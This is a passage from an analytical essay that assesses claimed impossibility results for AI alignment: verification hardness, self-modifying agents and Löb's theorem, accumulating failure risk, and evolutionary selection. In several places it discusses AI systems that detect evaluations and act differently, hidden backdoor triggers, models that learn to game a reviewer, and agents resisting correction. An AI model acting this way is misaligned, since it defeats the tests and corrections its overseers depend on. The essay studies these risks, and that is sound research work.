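wide. The derivation starts with the queries, finds a gap between them, and only then places the boundary between aligned and misaligned in the middle of that gap. This is like letting a doorman decide what to ask guests before telling him the minimum age. If the limit is eighteen and he has asked only whether they are over ten and over twenty, he will turn away some nineteen-year-olds, but nobody who knew the limit would ask those questions. An alignment target has to be in place before anyone judges a system, so the tester can know where the boundary is.

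If P = NP were proved, a polynomial-time algorithm could read any ReLU network and correctly decide whether some input in a given range breaks a linear requirement. That algorithm would be sound, complete and tractable, so the claim that this barrier would survive such a proof is also wrong for verifiers that can read the network.

To illustrate the trilemma, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but were inconclusive from 64% upwards. This is a limit of interval bounds, because a network this small can be checked exactly. Each ReLU switches along a straight line, and 32 lines cut the square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a program can determine whether the output ever falls below 0.5 by checking the corners of every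 piece, which takes well under a second.

Black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, is still limited. Suppose a chatbot behaves well unless a prompt contains one particular string of twenty random letters. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ such strings, so trying them all at a billion per second would take hundreds of billions of years. Without some knowledge of how the chatbot works, no feasible number of passed tests can rule out such a trigger. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) notes that filtering from outside the model can also be computationally hard in the worst case.

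### A paradox about learning

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) similarly proves that for any finite set of audit tests, some system passes them all but fails on an untested input. The paper then argues for the much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

The main argument is what Yao calls the enumeration paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules that good behaviour requires. To teach a system a rule, they have to provide examples that show exactly where the rule applies. To produce a complete set of such examples, they would need the complete list of rules, which they don't have.

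This argument would also rule out machines learning to recognise cats, which they can do. Nobody can list the rules that determine whether a picture shows a cat, which is why programmers gave up writing them by hand. But people can still label pictures as showing a cat or not, and the learner generalises from those labels to pictures that nobody labelled. Yao supports the first premise by citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who pointed out that people know more than they can put into words. The same observation undermines the last step, because people can label examples without being able to list the rules.

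Yao could reply that a cat recogniser makes mistakes, while the paradox is about perfect safety. That reply would make the conclusion more defensible but much less interesting, because surgeons and pilots also learn from incomplete examples and so could never be perfectly safe either. Besides, developers do not have to teach every rule by example. They can program some rules directly, such as a spending limit on an AI system that places orders.

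### Are safe systems too rare to find?

The first of five "pillars" Yao offers in support of the paradox is that safe systems have measure zero among all possible settings of a ReLU network's parameters. A line on a dartboard has measure zero because it has no area, so an infinitely sharp dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it. Yao gives each system a safety margin and counts it as safe if the margin is at least some number ε. Yao argues that any safe system can be made unsafe by moving its parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the margin.

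This works only for systems exactly at the limit. Yao states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so if a system has margin to spare, all sufficiently similar systems are also safe. These systems fill a small ball in parameter space, so the set of safe systems does not have measure zero.

Yao claims that the result extends to systems with a small rate of error. The proof of this treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true. Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 linear policies drawn at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, when a set of measure zero should have produced none.

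Safe settings may well be far rarer in large networks. Yao estimates that finding one by sampling a network with a million parameters would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ attempts. But nobody trains networks by sampling. Training adjusts the settings in the direction that improves the score, and this finds settings that make a network translate French or play chess, even though those are also vanishingly rare. So rarity alone is not enough to stop training from finding safe settings.

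Yao also argues that a training path will almost surely never meet the safe set, but takes as axioms that the set is extremely thin and that training paths avoid sets that thin. Another calculation assumes that exactly one function is safe, which makes it one in 65,536 when inputs have four bits. Yao's example is the function that always outputs 0, which can be written in one line of code even though it is such a tiny fraction of all functions.

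Whether training finds safe systems depends on what the score rewards, and in particular on whether it distinguishes good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good. We can learn very little about this from the proportion of safe systems among all possible ones.

### How much error makes checking hard?

The second pillar, that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete, is correct. A problem is coNP-complete when its opposite, here whether a harmful input exists, is NP-complete. Yao's proof, which resembles the one for ReLU networks, turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is always true.

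Yao adds that allowing some error does not help, and that a tolerance of one failure in a billion "falls squarely within this intractable region" for complex systems. The proof doesn't support this, because it covers only tolerances below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of bits in the input. Since there are $2^m$ inputs, such a tolerance doesn't allow even one bad input. If the input has 30 bits or more, one in a billion is larger than $2^{-m}$, so the proof does not apply. If it has fewer, there are at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

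For longer inputs, random testing can provide good evidence. If a system passes three billion independent tests, drawn at random from the inputs it will face, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a billion. This takes a lot of computation, but the amount does not grow exponentially with the length of the input.

Yao also describes a policy that uses a secret cryptographic key to decide when to cause a catastrophe, and concludes that detecting this is as hard as breaking the cryptography. But the policy causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it more than 99.9% of the time.

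Yao's best point is that worst cases matter more for AI systems than for sorting methods. Programmers accept sorting methods that are occasionally slow because the slow cases seldom come up. But attackers look for the inputs on which an AI system fails, and a capable system with bad goals might look for them too. Random tests reveal little about inputs that someone chooses on purpose. This is a good reason to want proofs rather than averages, but it does not show that proofs are impossible for a system that engineers design to be checkable.

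A related argument concerns rare disasters. A system that learns only from real examples needs something like a million of them to see a one-in-a-million event even once. But developers can also write examples of situations that have never occurred, much as airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators.

### Incompressible rules and opposed gradients

The fourth pillar is that safety consists of so many arbitrary rules, such as laws and taboos, that no feasible network could store them. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, Yao describes safety as "a highly compressible concept". Yao only sketches a proof, and estimates neither how much information the rules contain nor how much a network could store. As a rough estimate, a network with 100 billion parameters could store about 12.5 gigabytes at just one bit per parameter, which is the plain text of more than ten thousand books. A system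 can also look up a law it has not memorised, or follow a short, cautious rule such as asking before it does anything irreversible.

The last pillar concerns gradients, the directions in which small changes to the parameters improve some score fastest. Yao argues that for capable systems the gradients for capability and safety generally point in opposite directions, because capability comes from broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. But capability depends on exceptions too. A model that writes English has to learn that the past tense of "go" is "went", and one that plays chess has to learn when castling is illegal.

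Unless two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small change improves both scores. If they are exactly opposed, that may be a sign of success. Suppose developers train a system to maximise a weighted sum of capability $C$ and safety $S$. At the best point the total gradient is zero,

$$a \nabla C + b \nabla S = 0,$$

with positive weights $a$ and $b$, so the two gradients are opposed there unless both are zero. This means only that the easy improvements have run out. The system may be much safer than when training began.

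Experiments are needed to find out whether training for capability tends to reduce safety. Yao lists studies in which larger models made more errors on some tasks or remained easy to manipulate. These studies are good evidence that more capable models are not automatically safer, but not that greater capability makes them less safe.

In a second paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) also argues from what most possible systems are like. A universal approximator is a type of network that, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Yao argues that almost all functions are full of "catastrophes", and that networks able to approximate them must be full of them too. But a network that could learn any function may have learned a well-behaved one.

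In the paper, a "catastrophe" is a sudden change in output, which is not necessarily harmful. A heating system that switches on when the temperature drops below 18 degrees has one, and is meant to. Yao's best evidence is that tiny changes to a picture can make image classifiers badly wrong. This weakness is real and common, and the verification competition tests for it. But verification tools can also prove, for some pictures, that no change below a certain size has this effect.

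### What finite tests can show

Nobody can yet verify a large language model as a whole, so developers rely on tests. The philosopher Marcus Arvan, who wrote the Scientific American essay on unpredictable AI, objects that good test results always fit misaligned interpretations too, such as "this model is helpful until it controls the power grid". Developers cannot safely create all the conditions that would distinguish these from aligned interpretations. Arvan thinks examining the inside of the model does not help, because those findings can also be interpreted in many ways.

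The argument draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they lead to opposite predictions about emeralds dug up after that date.

People think a sudden change of behaviour is unlikely unless they know of something that would cause it. Hardly anyone expects blue emeralds, or expects a bridge that has carried every lorry so far to collapse under the next one.

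Unlike an emerald, a language model may be able to detect that it is being examined, and this could cause it to behave differently. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

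This makes good test results less informative, though it does not show that the model behaves worse when it suspects nothing. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test. If its reasoning shows suspicion in 96% of 1,000 tests, only about 40 tests could expose it, and possibly fewer, because the model may sometimes have suspicions that its reasoning does not show.

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. Researchers helped to uncover it by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use, or to design tests that they cannot distinguish from it. Such tests become harder to design as models get better at detecting the differences. A proof from the model's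 parameters would avoid the problem, because the parameters are the same whether or not the model detects a test.

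## Can a self-modifying AI be proved to stay aligned?

A proof about a model's parameters covers only those parameters, so it no longer applies if the system rewrites its own program or builds a successor. No algorithm can predict, for every program and every kind of change, whether an aligned program will still be aligned afterwards. But engineers can prove in advance that some self-modifying systems will stay aligned, if they restrict the changes those systems can make.

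### The persistence theorem

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a transition operator Φ, a computable function that maps the code x of any program to the code Φ(x) of its successor. Applying Φ repeatedly gives every future version of the system. Φ must depend only on a program's behaviour, so two programs with the same outputs must have successors with the same outputs.

Once people have settled which behaviours count as safe, they can define a set of programs:

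$$\text{PRESERVE} = \{x : x \text{ is safe if and only if } \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}\}.$$

A program belongs to PRESERVE if Φ doesn't change whether it is safe, so an unsafe program that stays unsafe also belongs. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to PRESERVE. It assumes that a program that never gives any output counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

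Membership in the set is a semantic property because it depends only on what a program does. It is non-trivial because the program with no output belongs to the set, while the safe program that Φ breaks does not. Membership is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita derives a "Safety-Generality Dichotomy" from this. Even if people know that a program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. Algorithms can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and such a system is no longer general.

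### Why the dichotomy does not follow

The theorem covers all programs, but the dichotomy is about programs that people already know to be safe. A question can be undecidable across all programs but easy to decide for a smaller group of them.

Gumbau Mezquita's own example shows this. A program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input. Φ replaces each program with one that keeps the old output for input 0 and runs for ever on every other input. No successor is safe, so an algorithm can always answer "no" when asked whether a safe program's successor will be safe, without looking at the program. PRESERVE is undecidable here only because it is exactly the set of unsafe programs. The only difficulty is finding out whether a program is safe now, which the dichotomy takes as known.

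Other operators do support the first half of the dichotomy. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and Φ replaces each program with a successor that treats every input n as the old program treated n + 1. The successor is then safe only if the old program outputs 0 on input 1. That output can depend on whether some other program ever stops, so no algorithm can correctly decide for every safe program whether its successor is safe. The dichotomy should therefore state that for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can predict in general whether a safe program will stay safe.

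The second half, that only a system that has stopped changing can be certified, fails because it relies on an avoidable assumption. The theorem assumes that Φ breaks at least one safe program, but engineers can choose an operator that never does. For example, the cat classifier's last step forces its output to lie between 0 and 1. If each update can rewrite everything except that step, and the rewritten part always finishes running, the classifier can keep changing for ever and a single proof at the start covers every version.

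Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if developers limit the system to a fixed set of permitted changes, but counts this as a loss of generality. If "general" means free to make any change, including changes that break the system's target, the dichotomy is true almost by definition. But a system could learn new languages, sciences and trades without being able to alter a final check on its outputs.

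Developers could also issue a new certificate after every change. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the check comes too late, because the new version is already acting while the verifier works. This is true only if the new version starts before the check finishes. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a system can wait, with some delay, and seL4's developers have shown that a proof can be kept up to date as code changes.

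Tests alone are a poor substitute for such a check. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of programs in which version t behaves well on inputs 0 to t and badly on every larger number. If testers add one input for each new version, every version passes its tests despite being unsafe. But a verifier that reads the code can find the condition that switches the behaviour.

### Changing only with a proof

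A system can avoid having to judge arbitrary changes to itself by making only changes that it has proved to be good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a system. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which measures expected future reward and takes into account the resources that computation uses.

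The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would give higher utility than keeping the current one. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Keeping the current program includes searching further and perhaps finding a better change later, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the switch globally optimal.

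It is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the utility function is a poor proxy for what people want, the machine will find provably better ways to maximise the proxy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that axioms about the environment contain assumed probabilities, so proofs based on them are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a fair objection to proofs about what will happen in the world, but it has less force when the target concerns only the program's outputs, as the classifier's does.

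A Gödel machine also has to reject any improvement that it cannot prove is one. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that some improvements will be missed if only improvements are accepted. In their model, a system proposes updates to itself, and an automatic gate accepts or rejects each one. Suppose a program scores 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise scores 0. Then no gate can accept all the updates that raise the score and no others.

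Like the proof for Melo and colleagues' model that contains its own verifier, this proof uses an update that runs the gate on the update's own code and is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, as is a procedure that always finds a real improvement in a list of proposals that contains one. A gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, never accepts a bad update, but for this score it fails to accept infinitely many good ones.

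A system stays aligned as long as its gate never accepts a bad update. If the gate also rejects some good updates, the system becomes less capable than it could have been, but no less aligned. The theorem therefore limits how much a system can safely improve, but doesn't rule out its staying aligned.

In practice, gates use time limits and finite lists of proposals. Moser and colleagues prove that such a gate can always be right about the score within the time limit by testing exhaustively. The self-referring update no longer works because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit.

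But a system can improve on the limited score while getting worse. Suppose it can solve ten tasks, but none within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough at one more task and unable to do another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the system can solve with unlimited time has fallen from ten to five. This can happen even though the gate makes no errors about the score. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

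### Löb's theorem

Proof-based self-modification runs into another problem when a system tries to build a successor that will also act on proofs. The problem comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that T can prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") only if it can prove P itself. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove □P → P for every statement P.

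The proof relies on three facts about T, which logicians call the Löb conditions:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also needs a statement L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Kurt Gödel showed how to write such statements in the language of arithmetic. Now suppose that T proves □P → P.

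1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → P).
2. By the first two facts, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By the third fact, □L gives □□L, so T proves □L → □P.
4. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
5. That is what L amounts to, so T proves L.
6. By the first fact, T proves □L.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". If T could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

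### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying AI. Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent cannot check all the successor's future actions one by one, because it would be building the successor to find actions it would not have found itself.

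The agent therefore has to reason in general terms that the successor will take an action only if T proves it safe, so whatever the successor does will be safe. To reach that conclusion, T must prove "if T proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" for every possible b. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent therefore can't approve the successor, even though both follow the same rule, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

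*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent cannot affirm even that its present reasoning is sound. If it demanded a proof of soundness before trusting any future reasoner, it would also have to reject its own unmodified future self, so the obstacle has little to do with successors being more dangerous.

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own proof system, but people can use a stronger system. Standard set theory proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, is true. If every agent in a chain of successors had to act on proofs in Peano arithmetic, people could use set theory to show that the whole chain acts safely, provided that any added axioms about the world are true. So Löb's theorem does not rule out an aligned chain, but it matters when developers want the agents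 to approve their successors on their own, or to replace the proof system itself.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way round this problem is to give the successor a weaker proof system that the agent's own system can prove sound. The successor then builds another agent with a still weaker system, and so on, so an agent that starts with five levels can approve only a limited chain of successors.

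Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless chain in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a chosen strength. One of them, parametric polymorphism, puts an unspecified number κ into the proof system. The version for κ can rely on proofs from the version for κ − 1. Since nothing in the system fixes the value of κ, every agent can follow the same written rules. But each agent's proof covers only an unspecified finite number of further steps, rather than all of them.

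Another approach changes the logic of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which are widely used in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring statements. It offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency but give up some of the usual assumptions about what a rational agent knows.

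An agent that trusts its successor too much can also fail to act. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point and can prove that its successor will press it. The agent can then leave the button to its successor, which can leave it to the next agent for the same reason, and no agent ever presses it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) lists this procrastination paradox among the obstacles to self-improvement, because changing the code later can always seem as good as changing it now.

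Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for such agents. Combining the steps of a logical proof doesn't weaken its conclusion, but combining probable beliefs can lower an agent's confidence. For example, an agent that is 99% sure of A, and 99% sure that A implies B, may be only 98% sure of B.

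In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues described a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, such as "my probability for this statement is below one half". A system with exact access to its own probabilities would contradict itself on this statement. Their system assigns it a probability of exactly one half, but can determine that probability only to within a margin of error, which can be as small as one likes. No computer could feasibly run their system.

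Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does come with an algorithm, though one far too slow to use. The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements, and it sets the prices so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. In the long run this gives the system well-founded beliefs about its own later beliefs. But its early beliefs can be almost anything, as Demski and colleagues point out, so it offers little protection against a serious mistake at the start.

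### Agents with no reason to change

Demski and colleagues also study whether an agent would want to change itself. They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties is not motivated to remove them from later versions of itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Their agents are "updateless", meaning they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

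The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves self-modification, because another plan produces the same behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as if it had. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out every future choice at once.

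Another of their theorems covers an agent that makes one choice at a time and does not know what it will choose later. This setting is more realistic, but the proof requires stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can alter only one other choice and can't set off further modifications. The agent also has to know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, like a chess player who knows the value of the next move without having found it. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and say they are a long way from offering practical advice.

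A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about later choices. If the agent misjudges how good its best later choice will be, self-modification becomes more attractive by at most the size of the error, and these errors shrink to zero on average as the agent learns. But an agent could meet this standard and still want to modify itself in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for ever, and a single modification might remove the property that developers wanted to keep.

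An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then has a reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy. In an earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found a way for an agent to evaluate the future using its current utility function, under which every optimal policy essentially leaves the agent unmodified. The theorem applies to agents that choose optimally, which real systems do not.

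All these results are about stability. An agent with a bad goal may have just as much reason to keep it, and to resist people who try to correct it. Developers who expect to make mistakes therefore also want corrigibility, which means that the AI does not interfere when people modify it. Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility as a matter of the AI trusting people and being content to let them act.

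### Training without proofs

Current models do not change in this way. Neither the model nor its developers prove that a training step is good before it changes the model's parameters. Developers have no proof of alignment for even one version of such a model, so they have no proof to extend to the next version. Löb's theorem is therefore not what prevents a guarantee for today's language models.

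The gates that Moser and colleagues describe are closer to current practice. AI agents write code, revise prompts and propose changes to their own components, and a set of tests or another model selects which changes to keep. In automated research systems such as The AI Scientist, one model generates ideas and runs experiments, and a second model or a fixed set of criteria evaluates the results. Because these systems work with limited time and finite lists of proposals, undecidability is a smaller risk than tests that measure only a proxy. A model that learns to predict its reviewer can produce changes that the reviewer approves but that make the system worse, even without containing a copy of the reviewer's code.

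Proofs can already help with the software around a model. A single proof that a permission check works, like the one in the seL4 kernel, covers every later version of the model, provided that the model cannot alter the check. The proof does not show that the model's advice is honest.

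## Do rare failures, competition and interaction undo alignment over time?

An AI system may fail very rarely even if nobody has proved it aligned. But a small chance of failure adds up over enough years or uses, and competition between AI systems might make failure more likely over time.

### The arithmetic of permanence

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of failing in a way that people can't undo. Its chance of avoiding such a failure is about 90% over a century, about 37% over 1,000 years ($0.999^{1000}$) and about 0.005% over 10,000 years. This chance tends to zero as the period gets longer.

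A repeated risk of failure is certain to end alignment eventually only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), an essay about how AI might evolve in the long run, one reader leaves out this condition when granting that "Everything that's possible will happen in infinite time." If the yearly chance of failure halves every century, a system with about a 10% chance of failing in the first century has about a 5% chance in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on. These add up to only about 20%, and the chance that the system never fails is about 82%.

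In general, let $p_t$ be the chance that the system fails in year $t$ if it has not failed before. Its chance of surviving $n$ years is

$$S_n = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

If each $p_t$ is below one, lasting survival is possible exactly when the sum $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \dots$ is finite. If the sum grows without limit, survival tends to zero, because $1-p \le e^{-p}$ and so $S_n \le e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_n)}$. If the sum is finite, the chances remaining after some year add up to less than one half. A system that survives through that year has a better than even chance of never failing, and its chance of surviving that long is above zero because each $p_t$ is below one.

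Even if the chance of failure falls every year, the chance of surviving forever can still be zero. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,001 in the first year, 1 in 1,002 in the second and so on, the system survives $n$ years with probability $1000/(1000+n)$. This probability is 50% after 1,000 years and 10% after 9,000, and it tends to zero as $n$ grows.

Engineers know how to make the chance of some kinds of failure fall quickly. Suppose a stored file has a 1% chance of being corrupted between checks. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03%, and with five copies it is about 0.001%. Adding a few copies every century would keep the sum of these chances over all time finite. Whether anything similar works for the behaviour of an AI system is an engineering question that this arithmetic doesn't settle.

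An 82% chance of lasting for ever is not a guarantee, and few people would accept an 18% chance of irreversible disaster. But "we cannot guarantee that it never fails" is a much weaker claim than "it will certainly fail".

### A billion uses a day

Großmann points out that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for a system that people use millions of times. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails 1,000 times a day. To fail less than once a year, it would need a failure rate below one in 365 billion.

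How much this matters depends on how serious the failures are. Most might be minor, such as wrong dates or bad recipes. If one failure in a billion were an irreversible disaster, the yearly chance of disaster would be about 0.04%, which leaves a 69% chance of getting through 1,000 years without one.

The calculation gives the number of failures but not how they are distributed. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so a person who finds a prompt that defeats one copy can use it on all of them. But developers can also repair every copy with one update. Großmann adds that an AI system able to copy itself could spread a failure to many others, and that competition may reward behaviour that helps a system persist at the expense of alignment. If so, the chance of failure would rise over time.

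### Machines that need a different world

The systems theorist Forrest Landry argues that it must rise. A writer who posts as Remmelt set out Landry's argument, known as substrate-needs convergence, in *The Control Problem* (2023). The argument concerns future machines that can maintain and replace all their own parts without people, which includes running the mines and chip factories. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, nobody can make such machines compatible with biological life, even in principle.

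*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* breaks the argument into nine steps:

1. No system can fully sense, model and control its environment.
2. Machines that repair, upgrade or copy themselves therefore have effects that even they can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects make parts of the system more inclined to grow than the system intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
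5. Holding back this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Digital machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The system therefore eventually destroys all biological life, whatever values it started with.

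A part of the machine that happens to cause more copies of itself becomes more common, so the selection in this argument does not require any part to want anything. Remmelt compares this to Toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of cat urine. Cats eat the rats, and the parasite reaches its next host. The parasite is far simpler than the rat whose behaviour it changes, and a stray piece of code might likewise be far simpler than the AI system it changes.

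The claim about physical needs starts from temperature. Factories melt silicon at over 1,400 °C and chips run best when very cold, while humans need surroundings near room temperature. Remmelt expects self-sufficient machines to gradually change the planet towards the conditions that suit them. Landry estimates that this would destroy the ecosystem in under 500 years. *The Control Problem* gives reasons why the change would be fast, such as how quickly factories can make new hardware, but no calculation.

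The claim about control rests on describing control as a loop in which a machine has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will happen next, compare the result with its values, and correct the difference. The machine misses something at each step. It also has far more interactions with its surroundings than parts to track them with, and adding parts adds more interactions.

### Can such a system correct its own errors?

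The most common reply is that small errors don't have to build up. In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a commenter notes that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and not pushing them to their limits. Since intelligence makes such precautions possible, a superintelligence should find it easier than people do to keep failures rare.

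Defenders of the argument accept that error correction works well for stored data, and in aviation, where the software does not keep changing, but they argue that it is much harder to say what counts as an error in a machine that learns. One of them writes that "control failures occur in all of the places where intelligence forgot to look" and cites a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight despite the company's inspection procedures and two earlier crashes of the same family of aircraft.

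This shows that procedures fail, which nobody in the discussion disputes. The argument holds only if failures accumulate faster than people repair them. After the Boeing accident, in which nobody died, regulators grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

Remmelt's better answer is that error correction is itself a form of selection. It removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves those it can't, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. But engineers can restore software from a clean earlier copy, which removes the undetected variants too. The system then also loses whatever it has learned since, unless someone can check that learning separately.

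Most of the nine steps are empirical claims about machines that don't exist yet, including that unforeseen effects will favour growth, that machines will outcompete living things, and that machines' needs will conflict with ours. The last claim is doubtful even for today's machines. Workers can stand a few metres from a furnace that melts silicon because the furnace keeps the heat in, and phones work in people's pockets. One commenter on *The Control Problem* adds that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Remmelt replies that selection would still favour machines that stayed on Earth, where the resources already are.

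To prove alignment impossible, the argument's defenders would have to show that the control needed always exceeds the control possible. Both sides treat this as the central question, but *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves the proof out as beyond its scope. The limits of control loops are not enough to prove it. A farmer can keep a field mostly free of weeds without knowing where every seed lies. Similarly, a machine has to correct only the effects that would otherwise grow into a disaster, and nobody has shown that there are too many of these to correct.

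The commenter who mentioned the solar system concludes that the considerations are "arguments for practical unsolvability, not absolute in-principle logical unsolvability". Remmelt answers that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be right, but establishing it would take evidence about real machines.

### Selection by markets and by people

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks made a less extreme version of the evolutionary argument, that ordinary competition may favour AI systems that persist and perform well over those that are aligned. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies survive. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly.

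*Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (Waldner, 2025) takes selection pressure on AI as a working assumption. Waldner expects this pressure to act through markets, institutions and rivalry between states, and to favour traits such as seeking power and hiding information. But Waldner also thinks institutions might keep cooperative systems competitive.

Selection favours different traits depending on who or what does the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by favouring tame animals, although a tame wolf would do badly in the wild. Developers, customers and regulators can likewise favour AI systems that behave well. But they can select only for what they observe, so a system that merely seems trustworthy may do as well as one that is.

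### Agents that learn from experience

Experiments can show whether selection and experience weaken alignment, at least over short periods. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents mathematical problems and let them either use a coding tool or reason without it. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 points from an agent's score, and reasoning alone subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents first saw up to five easy problems, which they could usually solve without the tool, and then attempted hard ones.

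Han and colleagues had trained some of the agents to use the tool when appropriate, with two common methods: DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, which rewards it for good attempts.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five easy ones | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
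| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

Tool use dropped sharply, and training did not prevent it. Han and colleagues describe such drift as a move towards self-interested strategies that earn higher rewards. On the hard problems, though, the model trained with GRPO gained about 0.2 units per problem by using tools less and lost about 0.7 through fewer correct answers. The agents seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from easy problems, which is more a learning error than a loss of alignment.

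The models' parameters also stayed the same throughout. Only the record of earlier results in the prompt changed, so deleting that record should undo the drift. An agent that updates its parameters from experience would be harder to reset without a copy of its earlier parameters.

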